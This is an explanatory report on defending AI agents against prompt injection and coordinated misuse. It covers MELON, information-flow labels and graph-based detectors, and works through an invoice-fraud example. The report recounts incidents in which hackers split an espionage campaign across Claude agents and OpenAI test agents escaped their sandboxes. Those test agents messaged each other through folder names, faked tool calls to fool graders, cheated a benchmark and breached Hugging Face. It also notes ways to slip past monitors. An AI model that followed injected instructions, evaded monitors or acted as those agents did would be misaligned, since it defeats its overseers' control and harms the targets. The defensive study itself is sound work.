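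A newer design, *AgentTracer* (2026), has the checker derive an authorised scope from the request before judging any action. In one example, a user asks the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. The scope includes reading the file, which the task requires, but not sending the file itself. The checker then compares both the agent's intention and its tool call with the scope. If the request were "pay the March invoices", changing a bank account would fall outside the scope, even if it seemed useful.

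### Running the agent again without its task

MELON, a defence by Zhu and colleagues, checks whether an agent's next action depends on its principal's request. It should if the agent is doing the principal's work, but an agent taken over by an injection would probably take the same action without the request. This check doesn't require judging what the task permits.

At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time with the same emails and database results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." MELON saves the tool calls that the agent proposes in this second run and compares them with the next call in the real run. It turns each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and raises an alarm if the similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

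In the invoice example, the masked run reads the hidden text and proposes changing supplier 4417's account. The real run proposes the same change, so MELON stops the session. MELON keeps the masked run's earlier proposals because the real agent may do some legitimate work before it gets to the attacker's instruction.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 51% to 1%, but it roughly doubles the cost of model calls. The share of user tasks completed fell from 80% to 68% without an attack and from 54% to 33% under the strongest attack, because stopping the session also leaves the user's work unfinished. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request to the agent raised completion under that attack to 52%.

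MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real risks, which is fair, but the users had asked for the work. Invoices would probably cause similar alarms, because an invoice is a request for payment and the masked run may propose the same payment that the head of accounts wants.

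The method also misses attacks that work through the text of the agent's reply. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 missed attacks and found that 73% achieved their aim in the reply and needed no suspicious tool call. For instance, the invoice could lead the agent to tell the head of accounts that supplier 4417 has moved banks, and she might then change the account herself.

Zhu and colleagues call the defence provable because they can bound its errors when it averages many masked runs with different neutral instructions. If *n* is the number of runs, θ the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity score for harmless actions, then

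chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²)

For 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the bound is about 1 in 3,000. But it requires the runs to make independent errors, and they will tend to be wrong together because they all use the same model and read the same invoice. Adding 100 runs at every step would also be very expensive.

### Labels that follow untrusted data

Information-flow control checks where the data in a tool call came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Data derived from several pieces is trusted only if all of them are. Before a consequential tool call, Fides checks the labels on the call and its arguments, and blocks the call if the policy requires trusted data and any of those labels is untrusted.

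This rule is very strict when applied to a whole conversation. Once the agent reads an invoice, everything it writes becomes untrusted, so it can no longer pay anyone. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name. A separate model with no tools can read the variable and answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, it carries too little information to contain an attacker's instruction, so the policy may let the agent act on it.

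The invoice agent could then pay the March invoices without reading them. The separate model reports whether each invoice matches its purchase order, and the agent takes the amount from the order and the account from the supplier database. The new account number for supplier 4417 appears only in the untrusted invoice, so the software blocks any attempt to write it to the database.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The undefended agent carried out 152 of the attacks, and none succeeded once the software enforced the policies. However, with enforcement on, the agent completed far fewer tasks when there was no attack.

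| Application | No defence | Labels on the whole conversation | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Task completion fell most in banking because tasks there often require the agent to read a document and follow the instructions in it, as an agent that handles invoices must. A stronger model helps when the agent merely struggles with variables, and OpenAI's o1 raised completion in travel from 41% to 68%. It can't help with tasks that the policy forbids.

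The test also gave the defence an advantage it would not have in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to decide for itself which of its data an outsider could have written, and someone has to adapt each tool to attach the labels.

Trust labels have to last as long as the data they describe. If a clerk copies an account number from a fraudulent email into the supplier database and the label is lost, the number will count as trusted when next month's payment is made. *SPA* (2026) extends label tracking to agents that keep data between requests. It rejects a call if even one argument is not trusted enough, and text keeps its low label after a separate model rewrites it.

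The opposite problem is label creep, in which labels spread from inputs that had no influence on the result. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs a model used and drops the labels of the others. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small agent model, it removed more label creep than the other methods and let no attack call through the policy. However, the estimate can be wrong, so part of the guarantee depends on its accuracy.

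Another remedy is to have a trusted party vouch for the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests human approval, or less restrictive labels for documents signed by a known source. A supplier that really had changed banks could sign its notice, and the company could verify the signature with a key it already held.

### Detection, and blocking by construction

A baseline, a second model and a masked run all estimate whether something is wrong. The software can halt a call based on these estimates, but some attacks will get through by chance. Fixed rules, signed mandates and labels refuse a whole class of calls whatever the language model writes, provided that the rules or labels are right and every call passes through the check. A refusal also alerts the company that the agent tried something outside its limits.

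In Costa and colleagues' results, 21 attacks succeeded when Fides ran without policy enforcement, and none succeeded with it. Without enforcement, Fides still hid untrusted text in variables, but the agent could open them.

Recent evaluations suggest that blocking remains safer but prevents a lot of useful work. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, Tool Filter blocked much legitimate work, and CaMeL, another system that restricts where untrusted data can go, also lost a lot of utility. Systems that set a plan at the start have trouble when the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

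The newest comparison, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), found that none of a selection of existing attacks worked on a recent model, even without a defence. On newly generated attacks, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not compared here |
| MELON | 20% | Not compared here |
| PromptArmor, which filters incoming text | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

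These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. MELON's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from a single attack, but the comparison does not show the large benefit it had in 2025. Mismatch checks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found this for MELON.

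### "Sort out my suppliers"

A request can be so broad that almost any action fits it. If the head of accounts asks the agent to "sort out my suppliers", updating a supplier's bank details is a reasonable part of the job. A check against the recorded request may allow the update, and a second model reviewing it will probably approve it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and leaves the agent to follow whatever instructions it reads.

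Fixed rules and labels still block the hidden update, because neither depends on how the request is worded. But they also block genuine changes of bank details, which may be what she wanted.

*MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, offers a useful rule that content the agent reads may supply a missing detail for an authorised operation but may not authorise a new one. For example, if the head of accounts requested an address correction, a supplier's letter could supply the postcode but could not add a change of bank account. Even the instruction "do what Ella tells you" would not authorise a transfer to Ella, although a request to pay her up to a stated amount would.

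Similarly, AgentTracer's checker fills gaps in a request from outside content only when the request explicitly names a source for the missing information, and the added details can't widen what the user authorised.

Under such rules, an instruction as vague as "sort out my suppliers" permits few consequential actions, so the agent has to ask. It could draft a list of changes for the head of accounts to approve, but that person might overlook an attacker's change on line 23 of 40. The list would need to put bank account changes first and show the old account, the new one and the document that supplied it.

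### An emergency payment

Suppose a pipe bursts above a company's server room on a Saturday night. A plumber the company has never used wants €6,000 before starting work. The head of accounts forwards the plumber's email and tells the agent to pay at once. The payment is urgent, goes to a new account and has no purchase order, as in a typical fraud.

| Check | Likely response to the emergency payment |
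|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Refuse it, because there is no purchase order |
| Baseline | Flag it, because the payee and the time are unusual |
| Signed mandate | Ask for confirmation, if the mandate allows for new accounts |
| Second model | Approve it, because she asked for it |
| Masked run | Possibly flag it, because the email also asks for payment |
| Labels | Refuse it, because the account number came from an outside email |

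These responses are predictions from how each check works, not measurements. Relaxing the checks until they all approved the payment would also let many frauds through, so the company needs a way to make exceptions. In the example mandate, a payment to an unlisted account requires confirmation. The agent drafts the payment, and the head of accounts signs the exact account and amount. Only one such payment is allowed per day, which limits the loss if she approves a fraudulent one.

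Her signature is useful only if she learns something before she gives it. She learns nothing new by rereading the account number in the plumber's email, but she could find the plumber's telephone number in a public directory and call to ask for the account number. That takes a few minutes, which is acceptable for a rare payment but not for every unusual tool call. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation wear people out and that attackers can trick the person who approves them.

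### When the task description is false

Every check that uses the task description assumes the description is true. Suppose a fraudster calls the head of accounts, pretends to be supplier 4417 and gives her a new account number. She then tells the agent to update the account and pay the March invoice. The update matches her request, so these checks would not flag it.

A record of the request therefore matches the action, and comparing them with a second model reveals no mismatch. MELON's masked run does not propose the update, because the instruction came from the head of accounts and not from the invoice, so MELON does not flag the real run. Labels don't help either, since Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted. The same happens if a thief logs in as the head of accounts, or if another agent passes on a task she never set and the invoice agent accepts it as hers.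 Delegation records don't make a false task legitimate, though they may help trace it afterwards.

Cryptography can prove that someone's key signed a request, but Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that the person understood and intended the request's specific effect. Proving understanding and intent remains an open problem, especially when someone approves a general goal and a language model chooses the steps.

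Only checks that don't rely on the task description still work. A baseline would flag the change of bank account no matter who asked for it. A fixed rule could hold every such change until someone has called the supplier on the number on file before the request. That call tests whether the supplier has moved banks, which the agent's other checks don't verify.

A task description can also be true but incomplete. In the fraud split across four agents, each action fits the task of the agent that carries it out, so each action passes the check on its own.

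## What does misuse spread over many agents look like?

Two real incidents posed the same problem as the fraud split across four agents, on a much larger scale. In 2025, hackers spied on organisations by giving each of many AI agents a small part of the work. In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages and broke into another company together.

### An espionage campaign cut into small jobs

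Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about thirty organisations by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and says is sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers did most of the work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

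The hackers' own software divided each intrusion into jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software collected the results from all the sessions and used them to decide what to request next, so everyone else saw only part of the operation:

- An agent saw its own job, presented as a routine technical request.
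- A target could see activity on its own network, but not the attacks on the other organisations.
- Anthropic could see the sessions that used Claude, but not any work the hackers did with other models.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but does not say which signal first linked the accounts.

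Some of the evidence Anthropic describes means little in a single session. At the peak, the agents sent thousands of requests, several per second. No person could type that fast, but a company's legitimate agents can work at the same speed. The agents also took in far more data than they wrote, which Anthropic treats as a sign that they were analysing stolen information. An agent that summarises invoices would show a similar imbalance.

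The pattern is clearer when an investigator compares the sessions that attacked the same target. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and attacking it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. The agents also kept files of the services and credentials they had found, so that operators could resume an attack or hand it to another team. An investigator can link sessions in which the same file appears.

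Investigators can't assume such files are accurate, however, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The account of the campaign is also Anthropic's own, and it leaves out how long the hackers had been active before mid-September. The ten days are therefore the time it took to map the operation, not the time it went unnoticed.

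### The agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and some began leaving each other messages in its folder names.

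Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the benchmark, and many had tasks that could not be solved as intended.

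Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had tampered with them. The incident is therefore a large, well-documented case of overreach, the kind of misuse for which there had been the least evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face saw all of it while it was happening. The timeline below uses dates from OpenAI's technical report, METR's investigation and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

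| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from OpenAI's research environment | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took over the package server | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue |
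| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the takeover, and they shut the server down |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards on the rebuilt server | OpenAI had resumed its security tests |
| 10 July | Shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems and spread through them | OpenAI reports no alert |
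| 13 July | Copied source code, then lost access | Hugging Face cut off the intruders |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual requests linked to the package server |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
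| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

### What OpenAI's alarms showed

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a security test were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the server failed a week later, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found in the server, but the agents found new ones and were exchanging messages again within about a day of the tests resuming.

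Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert was one it failed to act on. The monitoring tool worked, and people correctly identified the source, but they treated the alert as part of a test that was supposed to involve hacking.

An alert about a different attack finally exposed the breach. On 19 July, agents in later test runs were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the responders initially had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. While investigating, they found an account at a third company where agents had stored files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced.

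Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials the agents used after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the same third-party account and the name of OpenAI's package server. One match might have been a coincidence, since some of the agents' credentials had been exposed on the public internet, but three made a common source very likely. The companies made the connection only when they compared records, four days after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

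### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it caught the intrusion by correlating several alerts from its own systems. The agents first extracted data from a production machine early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that the weekend slowed its response, although the company does not say so.

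Hugging Face's investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data, so they ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. The company says the work took hours instead of days. Its later technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, sorts about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July.

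Even with all these records, Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the attack. It described one autonomous system working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an openly available one without restrictions. To the target, hundreds of agents organising themselves looked much like a fleet run by an attacker.

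### Organiser, collaboration or common cause

Agents that act alike may be following an outside organiser, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, or coordinating among themselves, as in the attack on Hugging Face. They may also have no connection except a common cause. Suppose thirty of the company's 200 agents read the same supplier newsletter, which contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. If all thirty follow it, they will try to enter the same account number without having communicated with each other.

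The table shows the traces to expect in each case.

| Trace | Outside organiser | Agents coordinating among themselves | Common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common targets | The organiser's list, spread over sessions or accounts | Targets that agents propose to each other | Whatever the document or task points to |
| Timing | A job starts once another has produced its results | Agents change course soon after a message | Each agent acts after meeting the cause |
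| Messages | Between the agents and the organiser's software | Between the agents | None between the agents |
| Reused credentials | One session finds a key and another receives it | Agents share keys with each other | The same key, if the cause supplies it |
| Shared wording | Repeated phrases in the organiser's requests | Names and conventions that spread between agents | Phrases from the document, or habits of the same model |

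Shared targets are the weakest evidence, because they appear in all three columns. On 26 May, agents at OpenAI used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. The target, the kind of credential and the company were the same as in the July breach, but the activity came from an unrelated research job, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two.

Timing is more informative when a change follows a particular message. On 11 July, an agent confirmed on the message board that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. But a simultaneous change doesn't always mean the agents coordinated it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. METR found no earlier discussion of withdrawing and thinks an outside process probably shut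 them down.

Messages are the best evidence that agents are coordinating. The ones at OpenAI were easy to recognise once someone knew where to look. Most began with "zz", probably to keep them at the top of the folder listing. Agents named themselves, assigned work and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop others interfering with shared projects. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

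Shared wording is harder to interpret. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board. About five hours later, another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. More mailboxes followed, and hours later another agent copied the idea from one of these newer ones. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the first two had probably invented the mailbox separately. Agents that run on the same model and face the same problem will often have the same idea. The mailbox names alone would suggest that a single convention had spread through the group.

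Reused credentials are stronger evidence, though they don't prove that agents communicated. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used it to give themselves administrator access. The key links the two groups' actions, but the later agents didn't need to exchange messages with the earlier ones to use it. Two thieves could also find the same key in public independently.

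### How one kind becomes another

A common cause can also bring agents together. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for another way to get a passing score, and many searched the same server, where they found each other. An investigator who looked only at the first hours might have seen many agents probing one server for the same reason and correctly concluded that they were not yet working together.

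An organiser can also emerge from among the agents themselves. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. The agents' own records were needed to rule out a person behind the assignments, which an observer who saw only the assignments might assume. The records showed that PHASEONE[big] had started with an ordinary test task and found the board by itself.

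Those records can be unreliable. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents wanted to deceive the program they believed would mark their work. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but a more careful fake would be harder to find. Names on the message board were also unreliable because anyone could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages, but one of the agents acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

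METR also had too much material to read, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse them over six days. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and METR says they made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers too charitably. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so METR could not rule out that the agents doing its analysis had misled it.

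The main findings are better supported than the individual stories. METR picked 100 messages at random, searched its transcripts for the action that produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and supplied the data, so the figures describe only this board during that week. They don't show how often agents coordinate in other settings, whether software can find such groups automatically, or how often it mistakes a common cause for coordination.

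### Would decoys have stopped the intrusion?

Tracebit, which sells canaries, claims that decoys would have triggered alerts at many stages of the Hugging Face intrusion. The claim is based on a reconstruction, not a test, but we can use OpenAI's timeline to judge how plausible it is.

The agents collected credentials at almost every stage and often checked whether they worked. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face machine exposed its settings to them, including real credentials. Twenty-six minutes later, credentials from Hugging Face were on the message board. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. If the settings had included a canary cloud key and an agent had tested it that morning, Hugging Face could have had several hours' warning, even if the alert took half an hour to arrive.

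Later that day and on 12 July, the agents gathered secrets from more machines and confirmed that tokens for the company's messaging service worked. A canary among those secrets would also have had a good chance of firing, because the agents were testing credentials, just as the intruder at Grafana Labs set off a canary by testing stolen keys.

The claim depends on details that nobody has tested. Hugging Face would have had to place its decoys before knowing which route the agents would take. The agents had plenty of real credentials and might never have tried a canary. METR also describes agents warning newcomers not to look at an answer that they believed would disqualify them, and a warning about a decoy could have spread the same way. But if one agent had posted a canary before any of them recognised it, many others might have tried it, and their attempts would have linked sandboxes that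 otherwise seemed unrelated.

A canary would probably not have identified OpenAI. The agents sent much of their traffic through other companies' services, so the alert might have given only an intermediary's address.

OpenAI now plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but that doesn't show that decoys would have worked in July. OpenAI also says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Either tool would have helped only if people had acted on the alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alarm and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue.

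## How can the actions of separate agents be tied together?

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records a week after the breach ended. Software can look for such connections while the agents are still working. The simplest method is to count how many agents use the same tool at about the same time.

### Three agents in one minute

*T-Ron* is an open-source library that checks agents' calls to MCP tools before the tools carry them out. Its source code includes a rule that raises an alarm when three different agents call the same tool within 60 seconds, although its documentation still lists the detection of coordinated attacks as future work. The rule works like this:

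```
window = 60 seconds
threshold = 3 agents

on each call (agent, tool, now):
    delete calls to this tool older than now - window
    add (agent, now) to the calls for this tool
    count the different agents in that list
    if the count is at least the threshold:
        raise an alarm
```

How many false alarms this causes depends on how often agents use the tool. Suppose each of the company's 200 agents calls a shared search tool twice an hour, at random times and independently of the others. If *c* is an agent's average number of calls in a window, then

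chance that the agent calls at least once = 1 − e^(−*c*)

Here *c* is 2/60, so the chance is about 3.3%, and about 6.6 different agents call the tool in an average minute. At least three agents call it in 96% of minutes, which meets the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for tools that agents use less often.

| Each agent calls the tool | Different agents in an average minute | Minutes that reach the threshold | False alarms |
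|---|---|---|---|
| Twice an hour | 6.6 | 96% | About 9,500 a day |
| Once a day | 0.14 | 0.04% | About 1.7 a day |
| Once in 30 days | 0.005 | 1.6 in 100 million | About one in 39 years |

The last column counts every call that triggers the alarm, because the rule covers the 60 seconds before each agent call.

The rule is useless for the search tool. It would work very well for an administrative tool that each agent uses once a month if the agents acted independently, but scheduled jobs can make them act together. If twelve agents all use the administrative tool at 02:00 on the first of the month to renew their credentials, the rule raises ten alarms every month. An outage can have the same effect when many agents retry their work at once. The company could exempt the scheduled job, but an attacker who learned the schedule could then act at 02:00 too.

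A 60-second window misses slow operations. If an attacker's agents take turns calling the administrative tool every 31 seconds, no window contains more than two calls. They could make nearly 2,800 calls a day without an alarm, as long as nobody else used the tool. A longer window would catch them but bring back the false alarms. With a one-day window, each agent would average 1/30 of a call per window, the same as for the search tool, and 96% of days would reach the threshold.

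The rule also misses the fraud split across four agents, however fast they work, because each agent uses a different tool and the rule counts each tool separately.

### Which agents normally communicate

A company can draw a graph of its agents, with a link from one agent to another whenever the first sends the second a message or a task. This requires the sender, recipient and time of every message. The company records the links that appear during a few weeks of normal work, then raises an alarm when a new one appears.

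The company's 200 agents have 39,800 possible one-way links. If ordinary work uses 600 of them, a compromised agent that contacted another agent at random would have a 98.5% chance of creating a new link. New workflows also create new links, but the company can add those to its list of expected links when it approves each workflow.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* also recommends tracking how often agents exchange messages, how quickly they respond and how many errors each pair produces, but it gives no detection rates. If an agent was compromised before the measurements began, a baseline built from them will record its links as normal. *SentinelAgent* (2025) avoids this by taking the permitted links from the system's design and comparing them with the links that appear when the agents run.

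An attack can travel entirely along links that agents normally use, so a check for new links would miss it. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Threats in Multi-Agent Orchestration Systems*, gives an invented example of three customer-support agents. The first reads a complaint containing a hidden instruction and asks the second for records, as it usually does, but this time the request covers a whole group of customers. The second agent therefore fetches 2,400 records instead of one and passes them to the third, which emails a summary to an approved partner. Ben Naim proposes a baseline that covers what each link normally carries, such as the usual scope of a request, as well as which links exist. He works for a company that sells detection software, and he reports no measurements.

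Some detectors calculate how unusual each agent or link is. *AegisMCP* (2025) scores the links between agents, MCP servers and tools as they appear, and is small enough to run on home devices. *SAIGuard* (2026) flags agents whose output differs from that of their neighbours in the graph. This method could fail if a hidden instruction reached a whole group at once, because each agent would then resemble its neighbours.

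Other systems decide which agents to isolate. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the defence cuts every link to and from an agent with a high score. *PropGuard* (2026) starts from suspicious agents and uses a language model to follow the messages they sent and look for others they may have influenced. It prompts the model to treat missing a compromised agent as worse than including a harmless one. That makes sense when choosing which agents to investigate, but if the company cut off every agent on the list, it might stop its own payments.

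Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, tested G-Safeguard, a detector that uses a graph of agents' messages, on ten attack scenarios. It had a recall of only 19% and a precision of 6.5%. The test was probably unfair, because the detector had to find the malicious parts of each attack, which could include files and programs as well as agents, and a graph of messages doesn't contain files or programs.

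Agents can also communicate without sending each other messages. OpenAI's agents did so through folder names on a package server, so a log of direct messages would have shown no links between them. To detect such links, a company has to record which agents write to a shared store and which later read from it. Many agents share stores for good reasons, so these records will also show many ordinary links. But in OpenAI's tests each agent was supposed to work alone, so any link would have been suspicious.

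### Accounts that act in step

Agents under one attacker's control may behave alike even if no record shows them communicating. Security researchers have used this idea for years to find botnets, groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely.

Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, in *BotMiner*, look for machines that both communicate alike and misbehave alike. Their system needs a record of each connection leaving the network, including its time, addresses and size, and a log of suspicious activity. It works in four steps:

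1. It summarises each machine's connections to each outside address over a day in 52 numbers, which describe how often the machine connects and how much data it exchanges.
2. It groups machines whose numbers are similar.
3. It separately groups machines that show the same suspicious activity, such as sending spam or scanning the same network ports.
4. It scores each machine by how much its groups overlap, and reports machines that appear together in both kinds of group or in groups for different suspicious activities.

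The combination matters because either half alone would raise many false alarms. A file-sharing program can communicate like a botnet, and ordinary users also download programs.

Gu and colleagues added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to a day of traffic from a university network. Their system detected all eight, finding every bot in six, 258 of 259 in another and three of four in the last. Over ten days of ordinary traffic, it wrongly reported at most nine machines a day, or about 1% of those active. However, the recordings of the three largest botnets lacked the malicious activity. They assumed that their system would have detected this activity, partly because they had seen two of the botnets carry it out in separate runs.

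Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, applied a similar idea to accounts at Facebook and Instagram. For each action, their system, SynchroTrap, needs the account that took it, the time, and an object that ties it to other actions. The object can be the IP address the action came from or the action's target, such as a page the account liked.

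Two actions match if they share the object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The system then compares two accounts over a longer period, such as a week:

similarity = matched actions / (actions of A + actions of B − matched actions)

If two accounts each like ten pages in a week and eight of those likes match, their similarity is 8/12, or 67%. The system connects every pair above a chosen similarity and flags any connected group that is large enough.

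In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and found that 99% to 100% of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the type of activity. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because it comes from real attacks on a working service. But the samples included only accounts that SynchroTrap had flagged, so they can't show how many malicious accounts it missed.

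The grouping method can also pull in innocent accounts. If account A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. Shared addresses make this more likely. Cao and colleagues found that a few addresses served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day.

An attacker can avoid matches by spreading actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on the same object and still evade the system. If *w* is the number of matching windows in the period, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. For one-hour windows over a week, *w* is 168 and the limit has 50 digits, which is too large to offer practical protection. Their economic argument is more useful. Spreading the work out costs attackers money because they have a limited number of machines and customers who buy fake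 likes want them by a deadline.

AI agents weaken the contrast both methods rely on. Gu and colleagues expected bots to act alike because they run the same program, and Cao and colleagues observed that genuine users do different things at different times. But a company's legitimate agents are also programs, so thirty agents that start the same month-end job at 09:00 will look as synchronised as a botnet.

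The company could better catch the thirty agents misled by the supplier newsletter by matching actions on the new account number instead of the tool, and within a day instead of a minute. Legitimate agents rarely enter the same new account number independently, so the group would stand out among thousands of ordinary edits. Someone would still need to call the supplier to check whether it had really changed banks.

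Neither method suits an attack in which every agent does something different. Gu and colleagues exclude botnets whose operator gives each machine its own commands through its own channel, and they acknowledge that slow or delayed activity can evade their system. In the four-agent fraud, the only actions that share a tool or a target are the edit of the supplier's record and the payment that follows it. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) shows that researchers can find botnet-controlled accounts even when those accounts post nothing malicious, which would help when each part of a divided task looks harmless.

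### Following data from one agent to the next

Provenance tracking links actions by cause and effect rather than by similar behaviour. It builds a graph of which program read or wrote which file, which program started another, and what each sent over the network. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) notes that such a graph can link two causally related events however much time separates them. If one agent read a doctored file in March and another acted on it in May, the graph would still connect the two events.

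*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a poster by Wei, Shen and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, applies this to groups of agents. Its system, MAScope, needs messages, tool calls and the user's request from the agents' software, and a log of programs, files and network connections from the operating system. MAScope joins the two sets of records by time and by shared details such as file paths, which links an agent's tool call to what the computer did as a result.

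It then examines the history of each file and network address for three kinds of violation:

- The actions depart from what the user asked for.
- Sensitive data reaches a destination that should not have it.
- An agent does something outside its role.

Wei and colleagues work through an example with three agents. A web agent downloads a configuration document from an outside site. A coding agent reads the document and edits a database script. A third agent runs the script, which now contains code that sends a private login key to an outside server. Each action is routine on its own, but the joined record shows that the download led to the edit and the edit led to the theft. MAScope therefore reports that the agents departed from the request and leaked sensitive data.

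The poster describes this one case and gives no detection rates. Cai and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, tested a fuller version called AScope. They built ten attack scenarios, each with about 2,000 log entries, and marked the malicious parts by hand. AScope found 55 of 72 malicious agents, files and other items, with two false alarms. It reconstructed only 13 of 23 complete attack paths and produced three false ones, partly because it sometimes merged paths that crossed.

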